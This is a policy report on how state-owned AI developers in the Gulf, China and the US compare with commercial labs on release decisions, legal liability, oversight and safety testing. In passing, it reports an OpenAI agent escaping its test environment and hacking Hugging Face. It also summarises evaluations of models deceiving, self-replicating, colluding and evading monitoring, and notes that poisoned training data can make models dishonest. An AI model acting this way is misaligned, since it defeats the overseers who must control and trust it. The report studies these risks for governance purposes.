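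Criminals who lack the skill to retrain a large model can still download a version without safeguards if someone else publishes one. Tse and colleagues accept that retraining the largest models takes expensive computers and expertise, but only one capable team has to do it and release the result.

The framework also compares a model with what is already available. A model well behind the frontier adds little danger and needs only light checks, while one that surpassed the best closed models would need the most testing, including an outside audit. By this standard, TII and MBZUAI can release their current models with fairly simple precautions. Small increases in risk can still add up over many releases, so developers should review the total periodically.

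The result places a model in one of three zones. A developer can release a green model fully, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. In August 2026 Z.ai first gave the model to selected security partners, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This delays access for users but gives defenders a head start.

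The framework relies on overall judgement, so two careful developers could reach opposite decisions about the same model, and a developer that wants to release can probably find a reason. Z.ai has a commercial interest in keeping most releases possible. Resilience is hard to apply because people can download a model in countries with weak defences as easily as in those with strong ones. A ministry that considers only its own country's resilience will set the limit too high.

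Tse and colleagues also leave out loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That may be too optimistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the ability to evade monitoring among the flaws that products can inherit from an open model, and no developer could reliably fix every copy.

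A state developer loses no sales by releasing a model in stages. If it releases models to win influence, though, it still has a reason to hurry, because developers abroad are hard to win over once they have adapted someone else's model.

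## Which laws and outside checks reach a state developer

A developer that gives its models away has no sales to lose, but outsiders may still be able to punish it or make it disclose what it does. Regulators, courts, auditors, lawmakers, journalists and employees have some power over commercial labs, but most have less over state developers. Public ownership is one reason, and another is that some state developers are exempt from certain laws because their models are small.

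### Computing power and revenue in SB 53

California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic AI risks passed in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A large frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including its affiliates' revenue.

| Duty or penalty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
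|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Not punish safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow rules for managing catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Pay up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

California's SB 53 ties its strongest duties to revenue. A frontier developer with no revenue could fail to report an incident without risking the state's penalty, but its employees could still sue it for retaliation.

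However, the affiliate rule covers some state developers that sell very little. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer or is controlled by the developer or its owner. HUMAIN's owners include Aramco, which earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so HUMAIN would pass the revenue test. MBZUAI is a harder case because its owner is a government, and SB 53 does not specify whether a government counts as a "person" or its income as revenue.

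For now, the Gulf developers' known models fall outside SB 53 because training them took too little computing power, regardless of how much their owners earn. The law's threshold is 10²⁶ calculations. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per active parameter for every token. The largest K2 Horizon model has 23 billion active parameters, so MBZUAI would have needed about 725 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than open-weight developers have reported using. Falcon 180B used about 4% of the threshold.

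The California Assembly's *SB 53*, an analysis for lawmakers, says the bill's supporters raised its revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped independent audits to satisfy opponents. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. A test based on training spending instead of revenue would still protect small start-ups and would also cover a rich institute that sells nothing.

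SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small even for commercial labs. OpenAI lost about that much every ten minutes in a quarter when its operating loss was $13.5 billion. The law probably has more effect by forcing labs to publish information that journalists and investors can use.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the act exempts accredited universities doing academic research and Empire AI, the research consortium that New York State funds. SB 53 has no academic exemption, but it excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. California would therefore have little authority over a frontier model at Lawrence Livermore,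 even though the laboratory is in California.

### What the EU AI Act leaves uncovered

The EU AI Act expressly covers public bodies and free models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list uploading a model to a public repository as a way of placing it on the European market. But for the Act to apply, the developer must also supply the model "in the course of a commercial activity", which could exclude a purely academic project. TII would struggle to make that argument, because the related company AI71 sells products built on Falcon.

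The Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, to test for severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can also impose these duties on a smaller model if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. Developers of other general-purpose models mainly have to complete paperwork. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, those that release such models under a genuinely open licence do not need technical documentation or a representative in Europe, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

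K2 Horizon would have to be trained on about 72 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold, so it is probably below it. Unless the Commission designates the model, MBZUAI has no duty under these rules to test whether the model helps people make weapons. The same gap exists for small models from private companies, but it matters more for state developers because so few of their models are large.

Models that one developer commissions from another are harder to classify. Under the Commission's guidelines, an organisation that commissions a model and releases it under its own name is responsible for that model, which describes HUMAIN and humain-m3. But an organisation that modifies an existing model usually becomes responsible only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. One trillion extra tokens would exceed that threshold only if MiniMax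 had trained M3 on fewer than three trillion. The Commission decides such cases individually, so it could hold either company responsible.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* contains two other important exclusions. One covers AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It applies to private contractors as well as army laboratories, and it ends if someone also uses the system for civilian work. The other covers models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as testing before release. Intern-S1 is a scientific model, but the Shanghai laboratory would struggle to claim this exclusion because it released the model for anyone to use.

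The testing exclusion matters because a model can do damage before release. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act covers testing in real-world conditions, but an escape from a closed test is hard to classify. A ministry that uses a model only internally might never release it.

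The European Commission can fine a developer even if it has no revenue. Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Collecting €15 million from a foreign institute with no European office or assets would be difficult, however. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but that would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

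Enforcement has so far concentrated on the largest labs. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright. The Commission later named OpenAI and Anthropic, but no state developer. Developers of models released before August 2025, such as Falcon 180B and Jais, have until August 2027 to comply.

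### Consumer-protection agencies

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including foreign companies whose conduct causes foreseeable harm in the United States. Its powers mostly don't cover non-profit organisations and governments. It could therefore investigate false claims that HUMAIN or G42 made to American customers more easily than the same claims made by TII or Argonne.

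An agency can also block a service without the developer's cooperation. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company argued that European law did not apply to it. The order affected DeepSeek's app but not its downloadable models. Most Gulf and Chinese institutes distribute their models mainly as downloads, so blocking their apps would achieve even less.

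### When sovereign immunity blocks a lawsuit

Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, American courts cannot hear a lawsuit against a foreign state unless an exception applies. The protection extends to a state's agencies and to companies in which it directly owns a majority. *Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA)*, an outline of the law by legalrealist, notes that the Supreme Court held in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003) that indirect ownership does not count.

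TII and the Shanghai AI Laboratory would probably count as state agencies. HUMAIN might not, because the Saudi state owns it indirectly, through PIF and Aramco. If a court treated PIF as a separate body, HUMAIN would have no immunity.

The most useful exception concerns commercial activity. As GovInfo sets out, it applies when a lawsuit is based on one of these:

- commercial activity in the United States
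- an act in the United States connected with commercial activity elsewhere
- an act abroad, connected with commercial activity abroad, that has a direct effect in the United States

Courts decide whether a state's act is commercial or sovereign by looking at what the state did, regardless of its reasons. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the US Supreme Court treated Argentina's bonds as commercial because private companies also issue bonds, even though Argentina had issued them to deal with a currency crisis. Selling a chatbot is therefore still a commercial act, even if the state developer says it serves national independence.

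A federal judge in California has already applied this exception to PIF. In a 2023 dispute between LIV Golf, which PIF funds, and the PGA Tour, the judge ordered the fund to hand over evidence because its role in LIV was commercial. The parties settled before an appeals court ruled.

Suppose a hospital in Ohio pays TII for a model that deletes patient records. The hospital would have a good chance of getting past immunity. If a criminal instead downloads Falcon for free and uses it to defraud someone in Ohio, the victim's chance is much smaller. TII sold nothing, and the criminal's decision came between the release and the loss, so a court may not consider the effect direct.

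A second exception covers injury or damage in the United States, according to GovInfo's *Title 28*. Courts have often required the whole wrongful act to take place there. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an appeals court dismissed an American's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer in Maryland with spyware, partly because the planning had happened abroad. If a TII agent hacked Hugging Face from Abu Dhabi, Hugging Face could face the same obstacle in suing TII, but it would not face it in a suit against OpenAI.

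A state can also waive its immunity in a contract. Business customers could ask for such a waiver, but someone harmed by the model who has no contract with the developer could not. Even a claimant who wins may be unable to collect, because separate rules protect much of a foreign state's property.

American laboratories have a different kind of protection. People can sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but not for many policy decisions or for mistakes by independent contractors. They can often sue the contractor that runs the laboratory, but the Department of Energy usually reimburses the contractor for damages unless the contractor's managers acted in bad faith or committed serious misconduct. A successful lawsuit would compensate the victim, but because taxpayers would generally pay, the contractor would have less reason to be careful.

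### When the owner is also the regulator

If Abu Dhabi fined TII, one part of the government would pay another. The fine would hurt TII only if its funder refused to replace the money. Delaying a model's release could hurt more, but a regulator may hesitate to do that when its own superiors have promised the launch. Researchers have found that regulators in the United States show such leniency towards publicly owned power plants and water systems.

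In China the conflict extends to the people who write safety standards. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the country's main AI standards body, TC260, set up a safety working group in March 2026. The group's chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four vice-chairs come from state bodies responsible for cybersecurity, industry research, policing and security testing.

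Zhou's laboratory also trains models, so he could favour tests that its models pass easily, or rules that burden Alibaba more. In many countries, companies help write the standards for their own products, and there is no public evidence that Zhou has favoured his laboratory. At the group's first meeting, he called for preparation for frontier risks. Concordia AI, which is outside the state, has since joined the group, but it does not have the power to stop a weak standard.

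Authority is more concentrated in the Gulf than in China, where a ministry could object to a model that the city of Shanghai had funded. HUMAIN's chair, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, also chairs the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which sets AI policy and enforces the data-protection law. An official there who objected to a HUMAIN model would be challenging the chair of their own agency. G42's chair, Sheikh Tahnoon, also chairs the council responsible for Abu Dhabi's AI policy.

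Democracies have milder versions of the conflict. South Korea's science ministry enforces the country's AI law while choosing which national models to fund. New York has exempted the consortium it funds from the state's frontier AI law. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* notes that each EU country can decide to what extent its own public bodies can be fined under the AI Act's general penalty rules. The separate fines for general-purpose models are harder for a government to avoid, because the European Commission imposes them.

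### Chinese rules for institutes

State funding does not exempt an institute from regulation in China. Since August 2023, developers have had to register many generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM was among the first models to be approved, alongside products from Baidu and Zhipu.

| Rule | When it binds an institute | What it can miss |
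|---|---|---|
| Registration and security assessment | When it offers a service to the Chinese public that could influence opinion | Research and internal use |
| Content control | When it offers a service to the public | Dangerous abilities that are not politically sensitive |
| Ethics review | Before a project that falls under the rules begins | Problems that appear after approval |
| Technical standards | When a law, contract or regulator requires them | Risks that nobody has written a standard for |

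Ethics review reaches furthest into research. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes measures from April 2026 that require universities, research institutes and companies to create ethics committees. An earlier draft required this only "where conditions permit". Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts, and a review centre that did the first review cannot do the second.

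These measures let a committee question a Chinese institute's project before training starts, and SB 53 imposes no such duty on American developers. But an institute can appoint its own committee, whose members may be colleagues of the project's leader. The outside centres may not be fully independent either. The industry ministry helped issue the rules, and a think tank under it, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is considering opening a centre.

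The academy also tests models, and in February 2026 it added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark. It has usually published results without naming the models, so a reader could learn that some models failed without finding out whether the Shanghai laboratory's model was among them.

### Auditors, lawmakers and secrecy

American auditors and lawmakers have much more freedom to embarrass a state developer, and they can act without a customer complaint. DOE's inspector general can investigate a laboratory and its contractor, and the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress. Congressional committees can summon officials, demand documents and cut budgets.

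Auditors are best at finding wasted money and broken procedures. They could discover that Argonne had skipped a safety review of an AI model, but DOE would first have to require such reviews. Gulf and Chinese auditors also check public spending, but they report to the rulers or officials who control the developers. Saudi Arabia's appointed legislature and the UAE's partly appointed one are advisory, and China's rarely challenges the government in public.

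Secrecy weakens American oversight where the laboratories' knowledge is most valuable. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the NNSA and the laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. A June 2026 executive order created another classified process for testing models' cyberattack skills. Lawmakers with the right access can ask about the results but often cannot discuss them publicly. Some secrecy is necessary because an attacker could learn from a detailed report what to ask a model.

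Officials can also withhold results for political reasons. Asia Society says the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to pause publishing its evaluations in June. CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than most of the government, but it cannot block a release. Its director, Chris Fall, previously led the DOE office that funds Argonne, so he knows the laboratories but also has ties to an organisation he may need to criticise.

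### Journalists, employees and foreign partners

Local journalists have little freedom to investigate Gulf and Chinese developers. Reporters Without Borders' 2025 press freedom index ranked Saudi Arabia 162nd of 180 countries, the UAE 164th and China 178th, compared with 57th for the United States. Foreign critics can make up for some of this, as the ETH Zurich researchers did with K2 Think, but only when a developer publishes work they can examine, such as a model or a safety report.

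Employees know more than outsiders, but speaking out is riskier for them. SB 53 protects staff who manage the most serious safety risks at frontier developers, but not most of their colleagues. US federal law protects national laboratory workers who report wrongdoing, but they must take classified information to officials with clearance, not to journalists. Chinese researchers may face secrecy laws, and many foreign researchers in the Gulf depend on their employer for the right to live there. The EU's AI Office has a reporting tool for whistleblowers, but it cannot protect an employee in Riyadh from dismissal.

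Foreign partners have power over a state developer when they control something scarce. G42, for example, made concessions to get American chips. The US government has less influence over the Beijing Academy of AI because it put the academy on a trade blacklist in March 2025 and has little left to withhold.

| Check | Gulf developers | Chinese state institutes | US national laboratories | Commercial labs |
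|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI laws | Light EU duties; known models too small for SB 53 | Chinese rules at home; EU duties for models released there | State laws have little reach | Full duties for the largest labs |
| Consumer-protection agencies | Some power over companies, little over institutes | Little power abroad | Little power | Strong |
| Lawsuits | Possible in the US over paid services, difficult over free models | Similar in the US; courts at home answer to the party | Possible, but DOE often pays | Possible, including by strangers |
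| Public audit | Covers spending; auditors report to rulers | Covers spending; auditors report to the government | Strong, except where secrecy limits publication | Only for public contracts |
| Legislature | Advisory | Rarely challenges the government | Can question, investigate and cut funding | Can question and regulate |
| Press | Mostly foreign | Mostly foreign | Free, but cannot see secret work | Free, but depends on leaks and disclosures |
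| Whistleblowers | Weak protection | Weak protection | Protected if they use approved channels | Some safety staff protected |
| Foreign partners | Strong over chips, weak over models | Weak | Weak | Strong in countries where they sell |

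## Safety practices of state developers compared with commercial labs

The law requires little severe-risk testing of the Gulf developers, so most of the testing they do is voluntary. The most useful standard for judging it is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen state and commercial developers signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later. Each developer promised to publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025, explaining how it would test its models for severe risks and what it would do if a model crossed a threshold. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

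### Who kept the Seoul promise

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of published safety frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, the list included twelve frameworks from the twenty signatories. The table adds any later information.

| Signatory | Type | Latest information |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | State-linked | Published |
| TII | State | None listed in December 2025 |
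| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Partly state-owned | None of its own by June 2026; co-wrote general guidance on open-weight models in November |
| Mistral | Commercial | No full framework by June 2026 |
| MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection | Commercial | None listed in December 2025 |
| IBM, Samsung | Commercial | Published related documents that METR does not count |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Commercial | Published and later revised |
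| Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | Commercial | Published |

Eleven of the seventeen commercial signatories (65%) had published a framework, compared with one of the two state developers, or one of three if Zhipu is included. These numbers are too small to show that ownership matters, since a framework from TII would raise the state developers' rate from 50% to 100%.

Location fits the results better. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, but none of the three Chinese ones had, even though MiniMax and 01.AI are private companies. American labs have had growing legal reasons to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine AI companies, links recent updates at five of them to approaching deadlines under American and European law. Some of the seemingly voluntary caution at commercial labs is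 therefore probably preparation for regulation.

MiniMax, which was not known to have published the safety framework it promised, built humain-m3, the newest model from Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN. HUMAIN did not exist when the other companies signed in Seoul, and it never made the promise itself.

The Future of Life Institute reports that the commercial labs Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped published pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line, and that some cited what competitors might do. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced firm commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other labs don't.

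This is good evidence that commercial competition can make a developer less careful. A state developer with no sales to protect could keep such a pledge more easily. But nobody can tell whether a pledge will hold until a model comes close to the threshold, and state developers' models have been weaker.

### G42's framework

G42 set thresholds for two dangers, biological weapons and cyberattacks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the biological threshold, which a model crosses if it could help someone with only introductory knowledge of biology develop a weapon, or help design new weapons that would do much more damage. G42 says it may later add autonomous operation and advanced manipulation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several others already have thresholds for models that could speed up AI research.

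A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, which G42 divides into four levels.

| Level | Safeguards against misuse | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | Little needed; G42 may release the weights |
| 2 | Live monitoring, filtering of prompts, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Attack testing and gradual release | Encryption and access that needs more than one person |
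| 4 | Maximum safeguards | Maximum security |

G42 cannot enforce monitoring or filtering once it publishes a model's weights, so its decision about which models belong at level 1 matters more than any of its commitments for the higher levels.

A Frontier AI Governance Board inside G42 oversees the system and investigates breaches. G42 also promised annual transparency reports. It wrote the framework with help from METR and from SaferAI, a non-profit that grades companies' risk management.

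On paper, G42's framework compares well with commercial ones. METR checked twelve frameworks for nine elements, including security for model weights, a testing schedule and conditions for halting both development and deployment. Only six had all nine: those of G42, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. However, METR recorded only whether each element was present.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and G42 came third. Vague wording such as "we may consider" earned fewer points than a firm commitment.

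| Developer | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Stelling and colleagues had a conflict of interest because they did the work at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework. They disclosed this and published their reasons for every score so that others can check the scoring.

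G42's rank also depends heavily on its governance score. Without it, G42's average would be about 20%, and Meta and Google DeepMind would overtake it. Governance rules may also be less effective at G42 than at most companies, because its chair is the president's brother and an internal board seems unlikely to overrule him. G42 scored only 25% for having a senior executive in charge of risk, because it mentions a similar role without describing it in detail.

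Even a high score would only show that a developer had promised the right things. xAI committed in its framework to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually publish them. Stelling and colleagues add that an earlier draft of the framework set specific limits on cyberattack abilities, which Grok 4 would have exceeded, and that xAI removed these limits from the final version.

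G42 launched the reasoning model K2 Think with MBZUAI seven months after publishing its framework, so the model is the obvious place to look for the framework in use. The K2 Think paper reports safety tests covering refusals of dangerous requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), behaviour in long conversations and cybersecurity. But these tests mostly measured whether the model would refuse, while G42's thresholds depend on how much the model would help an attacker. Anyone who downloaded K2 Think could try to train the refusals away. G42's summary of the framework does not name any model that has gone through it.

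### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

Although the Shanghai AI Laboratory did not sign the Seoul commitments, it published a safety framework. It wrote the first version with Concordia AI and released it around the World AI Conference in July 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had kept their promise to publish one by then, so a state institute with little need for customers was the first in China to do so.

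The framework covers a model's deployment environment, threat sources and enabling capabilities. The later open-weight framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai covers the same three factors. The earlier framework also sets red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are concrete scenarios that could lead to them. In biology, for instance, a red line might be an attack with a dangerous virus, and a yellow line might be a model that can guide a beginner through the difficult laboratory steps.

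The lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones, much like those of the open-weight framework. A yellow model needs a controlled release, and a red one may require the developer to suspend both development and deployment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the website of AI45Lab's safety programme, sorts the dangers into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. The last group covers harms from many people using AI at once. These four categories cover a much wider range than G42's two.

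Version 2.0 has six stages, from identifying risks to governance. Tse and colleagues describe its red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. They consider it a weakness that many of its procedures assume the developer can limit who uses a model, monitor that use and withdraw the model if necessary. The laboratory gives its best-known models away, so it can do none of these things once they are released. Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote their open-weight framework partly to address this problem.

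### A risk study that left out the laboratory's own models

Shanghai AI Lab also tested models against the risk thresholds in its framework, which most organizations that write frameworks for others have not done. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) covers 18 models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The lab ran some of the general ability tests on Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

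| Risk | What a model had to do in one of the tests | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Break into a server and find a hidden piece of text | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Find the mistakes in a laboratory procedure | Most models could be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion | Change the opinion of a person or another model | Most models in the yellow zone |
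| Deception | Stay honest under pressure | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pursue the goal it was given and not a hidden one | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copy itself to another machine without supervision | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Collusion | Work with other agents to defraud people | No zone given |

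No model crossed a red line. The result is least certain for biology and chemistry, where the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models and said they would need a more detailed study of how an attack might happen before claiming more. They also found that newer models tended to get lower safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in February 2026 with 13 newer models and tested some remedies. They found that when 1% to 5% of the training examples were bad, a model could become dishonest about subjects the examples did not cover, which is important for anyone who adapts an open model. A new training method reduced how far models changed their opinions under manipulation by up to 62%, but reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection.

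The cyberattack results were soon out of date. AI Safety in China describes a related test by the laboratory and two partners in late 2025, in which none of the seven models got past real defences such as a web firewall. The Future of Life Institute reports that, within months, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks without human guidance.

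The studies are still useful public work because they name the models and cover dangers that Chinese regulators have mostly neglected. Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that Chinese companies generally treat safety as complying with the rules, which focus on controlling information. Several people also told them that labs short of computing power are more likely to test less thoroughly. Chinese companies have little reason to pay for such studies or for work like the laboratory's OpenCompass platform.

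But the Shanghai AI Laboratory included none of its own models in either study. It stopped adding models to the first study on 10 July 2025, about two weeks before it released Intern-S1, which could explain why that model is missing. The timing does not explain why the laboratory left out its older InternLM models, or why Intern-S1 was still missing from an update to which it could add models until the end of January 2026. The laboratory cannot have left out its own models for being too weak either, since the first study included Meta and Alibaba models with only 7 billion or 8 billion parameters.

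The omission matters most for biology and chemistry, because Intern-S1 is a scientific model. If most ordinary models could be in the yellow zone for these subjects, Intern-S1 could be too. In that case, the laboratory's own rules call for a controlled release, but anyone can download Intern-S1 for free. The laboratory may have tested the model privately and found no problem. But like a commercial lab, it has a reason to withhold a bad result, because it wants scientists to use the model, and it has no customers who could insist on seeing that result.

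### Chinese state tests that do not name the models

Other Chinese state bodies also test models, but they tell the public less. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank under the industry ministry, published tests of 15 open coding models in November 2025. Nine of the models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek.

CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high, according to AI Safety in China. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the models' outputs could do real damage without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced methods to get around their rules, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

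A company choosing a coding model would want to know which two were dangerous, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous. In another case, CAICT found that harmful answers from a Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack, but identified the model only as a domestic one released in 2025. It did name DeepSeek's R1 when it reported that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive subjects.

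Anonymity may encourage companies to register for CAICT's voluntary tests, because a bad result would not embarrass them publicly. CAICT can still tell a developer privately what to fix. But customers cannot leave a model over faults they do not know about, so anonymity removes much of the market discipline that testing could have supported.

CAICT's priorities also affect what it looks for. In its November 2025 report, it gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger severe but unlikely to occur soon. It also acknowledged that Chinese tests focus more on domestic laws and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks.

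Concordia AI, which is not part of the state, names the models it assesses, so naming them is clearly possible in China. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises its monitoring project, which compared models from 15 developers in 2025. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk scores, while the cyberattack risk scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and later fell. The highest score for loss of control rose by 50% in a year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that after a new version of the project began in July 2026, risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed an important threshold.

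### What developers publish about their own models

Leading commercial labs publish a system card with each major model. This long document describes how they tested the model for dangerous abilities and what they found. State developers usually publish much less when they launch a model. The first four rows of the table describe the main announcement or paper for each model, and the last three use information from the Future of Life Institute.

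| Model | Developer | What the developer reported | Severe-risk testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1 Arabic | TII | Scores on Arabic tests | No results |
| K2 Think | MBZUAI and G42 | Maths, science and coding scores; refusals and jailbreaks | Whether it refuses, not how useful its help would be |
| ALLaM 34B | HUMAIN | Ability in Arabic and general knowledge | No results |
| Intern-S1 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Scientific and general ability | No results; missing from both risk studies |
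| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Abilities and safety | Solid tests of AI research and scheming |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Abilities and safety | Broad tests, including by outsiders |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | Little about safety | Grade F for risk assessment |

There is little more public evidence about the safety of the newer models. HUMAIN's humain-m3 still has no public safety evaluation, and Artificial Analysis's outside tests of K2 Think V2 do not show whether the model could help an attacker.

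A developer may do more testing than it publishes, so an empty cell is weak evidence of carelessness. The difference is still large, and it is evidence against the idea that state developers use their freedom from the need to sell products to be more careful. If TII had spent an extra three months testing for dangerous abilities, it would have had good reason to say so. Developers rarely publish how long they spend on tests, so nobody can yet check directly whether state developers take more time.

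Having customers does not guarantee disclosure either. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and the partly state-owned Z.ai failed. Z.ai ranked fifth of the nine companies overall, ahead of four commercial ones, though the institute attributes Z.ai's rating mostly to Chinese regulation. Even OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although California's SB 53 already required it to report some.

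A developer's ownership doesn't reliably predict how open it is about extreme risk. In October 2025, Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, but none of those companies' leaders did.

State developers have one reasonable defence, that weaker models need less testing, and Tse and colleagues accept it. A biology test that takes experts months could be a poor use of money for a model as far behind the leaders as K2 Horizon.

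However, the defence weakens as frontier models improve. OpenAI warned in early 2025 that its deep research system, before the company added safeguards, was close to giving beginners real help with known biological threats, as METR notes. K2 Horizon came out about a year and a half later. MBZUAI compared it with commercial models from 2026, so it may well have passed the level of capability that worried OpenAI, even though it is far behind today's best models.

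K2 Horizon is also free to download, and Tse and colleagues set stricter limits for open models. Under those limits, a state developer might need to test a moderately capable open model for biological risks when a commercial lab hosting its own equally capable model would not yet need to.

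## Risk-taking under state ownership, in theory and in hazardous industries

State AI developers are too few and too new for their safety records to show how public ownership affects risk-taking. Economic models suggest that a state will sometimes be more careful than a company and sometimes less. Older industries provide some evidence, because governments and companies have both run power stations, waterworks and coal mines for decades.

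### What each decision-maker stands to lose

Suppose that whoever controls a model releases it if

B > p × H

B is the benefit they expect, p is the chance of a disaster and H is the part of the harm they would bear. The table applies this rule to a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, when releasing it would bring the decision-maker $0.1 billion.

| Decision-maker | Harm it would bear | Expected loss | Decision |
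|---|---|---|---|
| A company that can lose at most $5 billion | $5 billion | $0.05 billion | Release |
| A state that would suffer 20% of the harm | $20 billion | $0.2 billion | Hold back |
| The whole world | $100 billion | $1 billion | Hold back |

The state is more careful than the company here, though it still ignores 80% of the harm. If prestige raises its benefit to $0.3 billion, the state releases the model too.

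The company releases the model because it cannot lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) named this limit on liability.

The gap between the company's expected loss and the state's widens as the possible harm grows. If the model could cause $10 trillion of harm, the company's expected loss would still be $50 million, but the state's would rise to $20 billion. In theory, then, a state's advantage over a company is greatest for the worst disasters.

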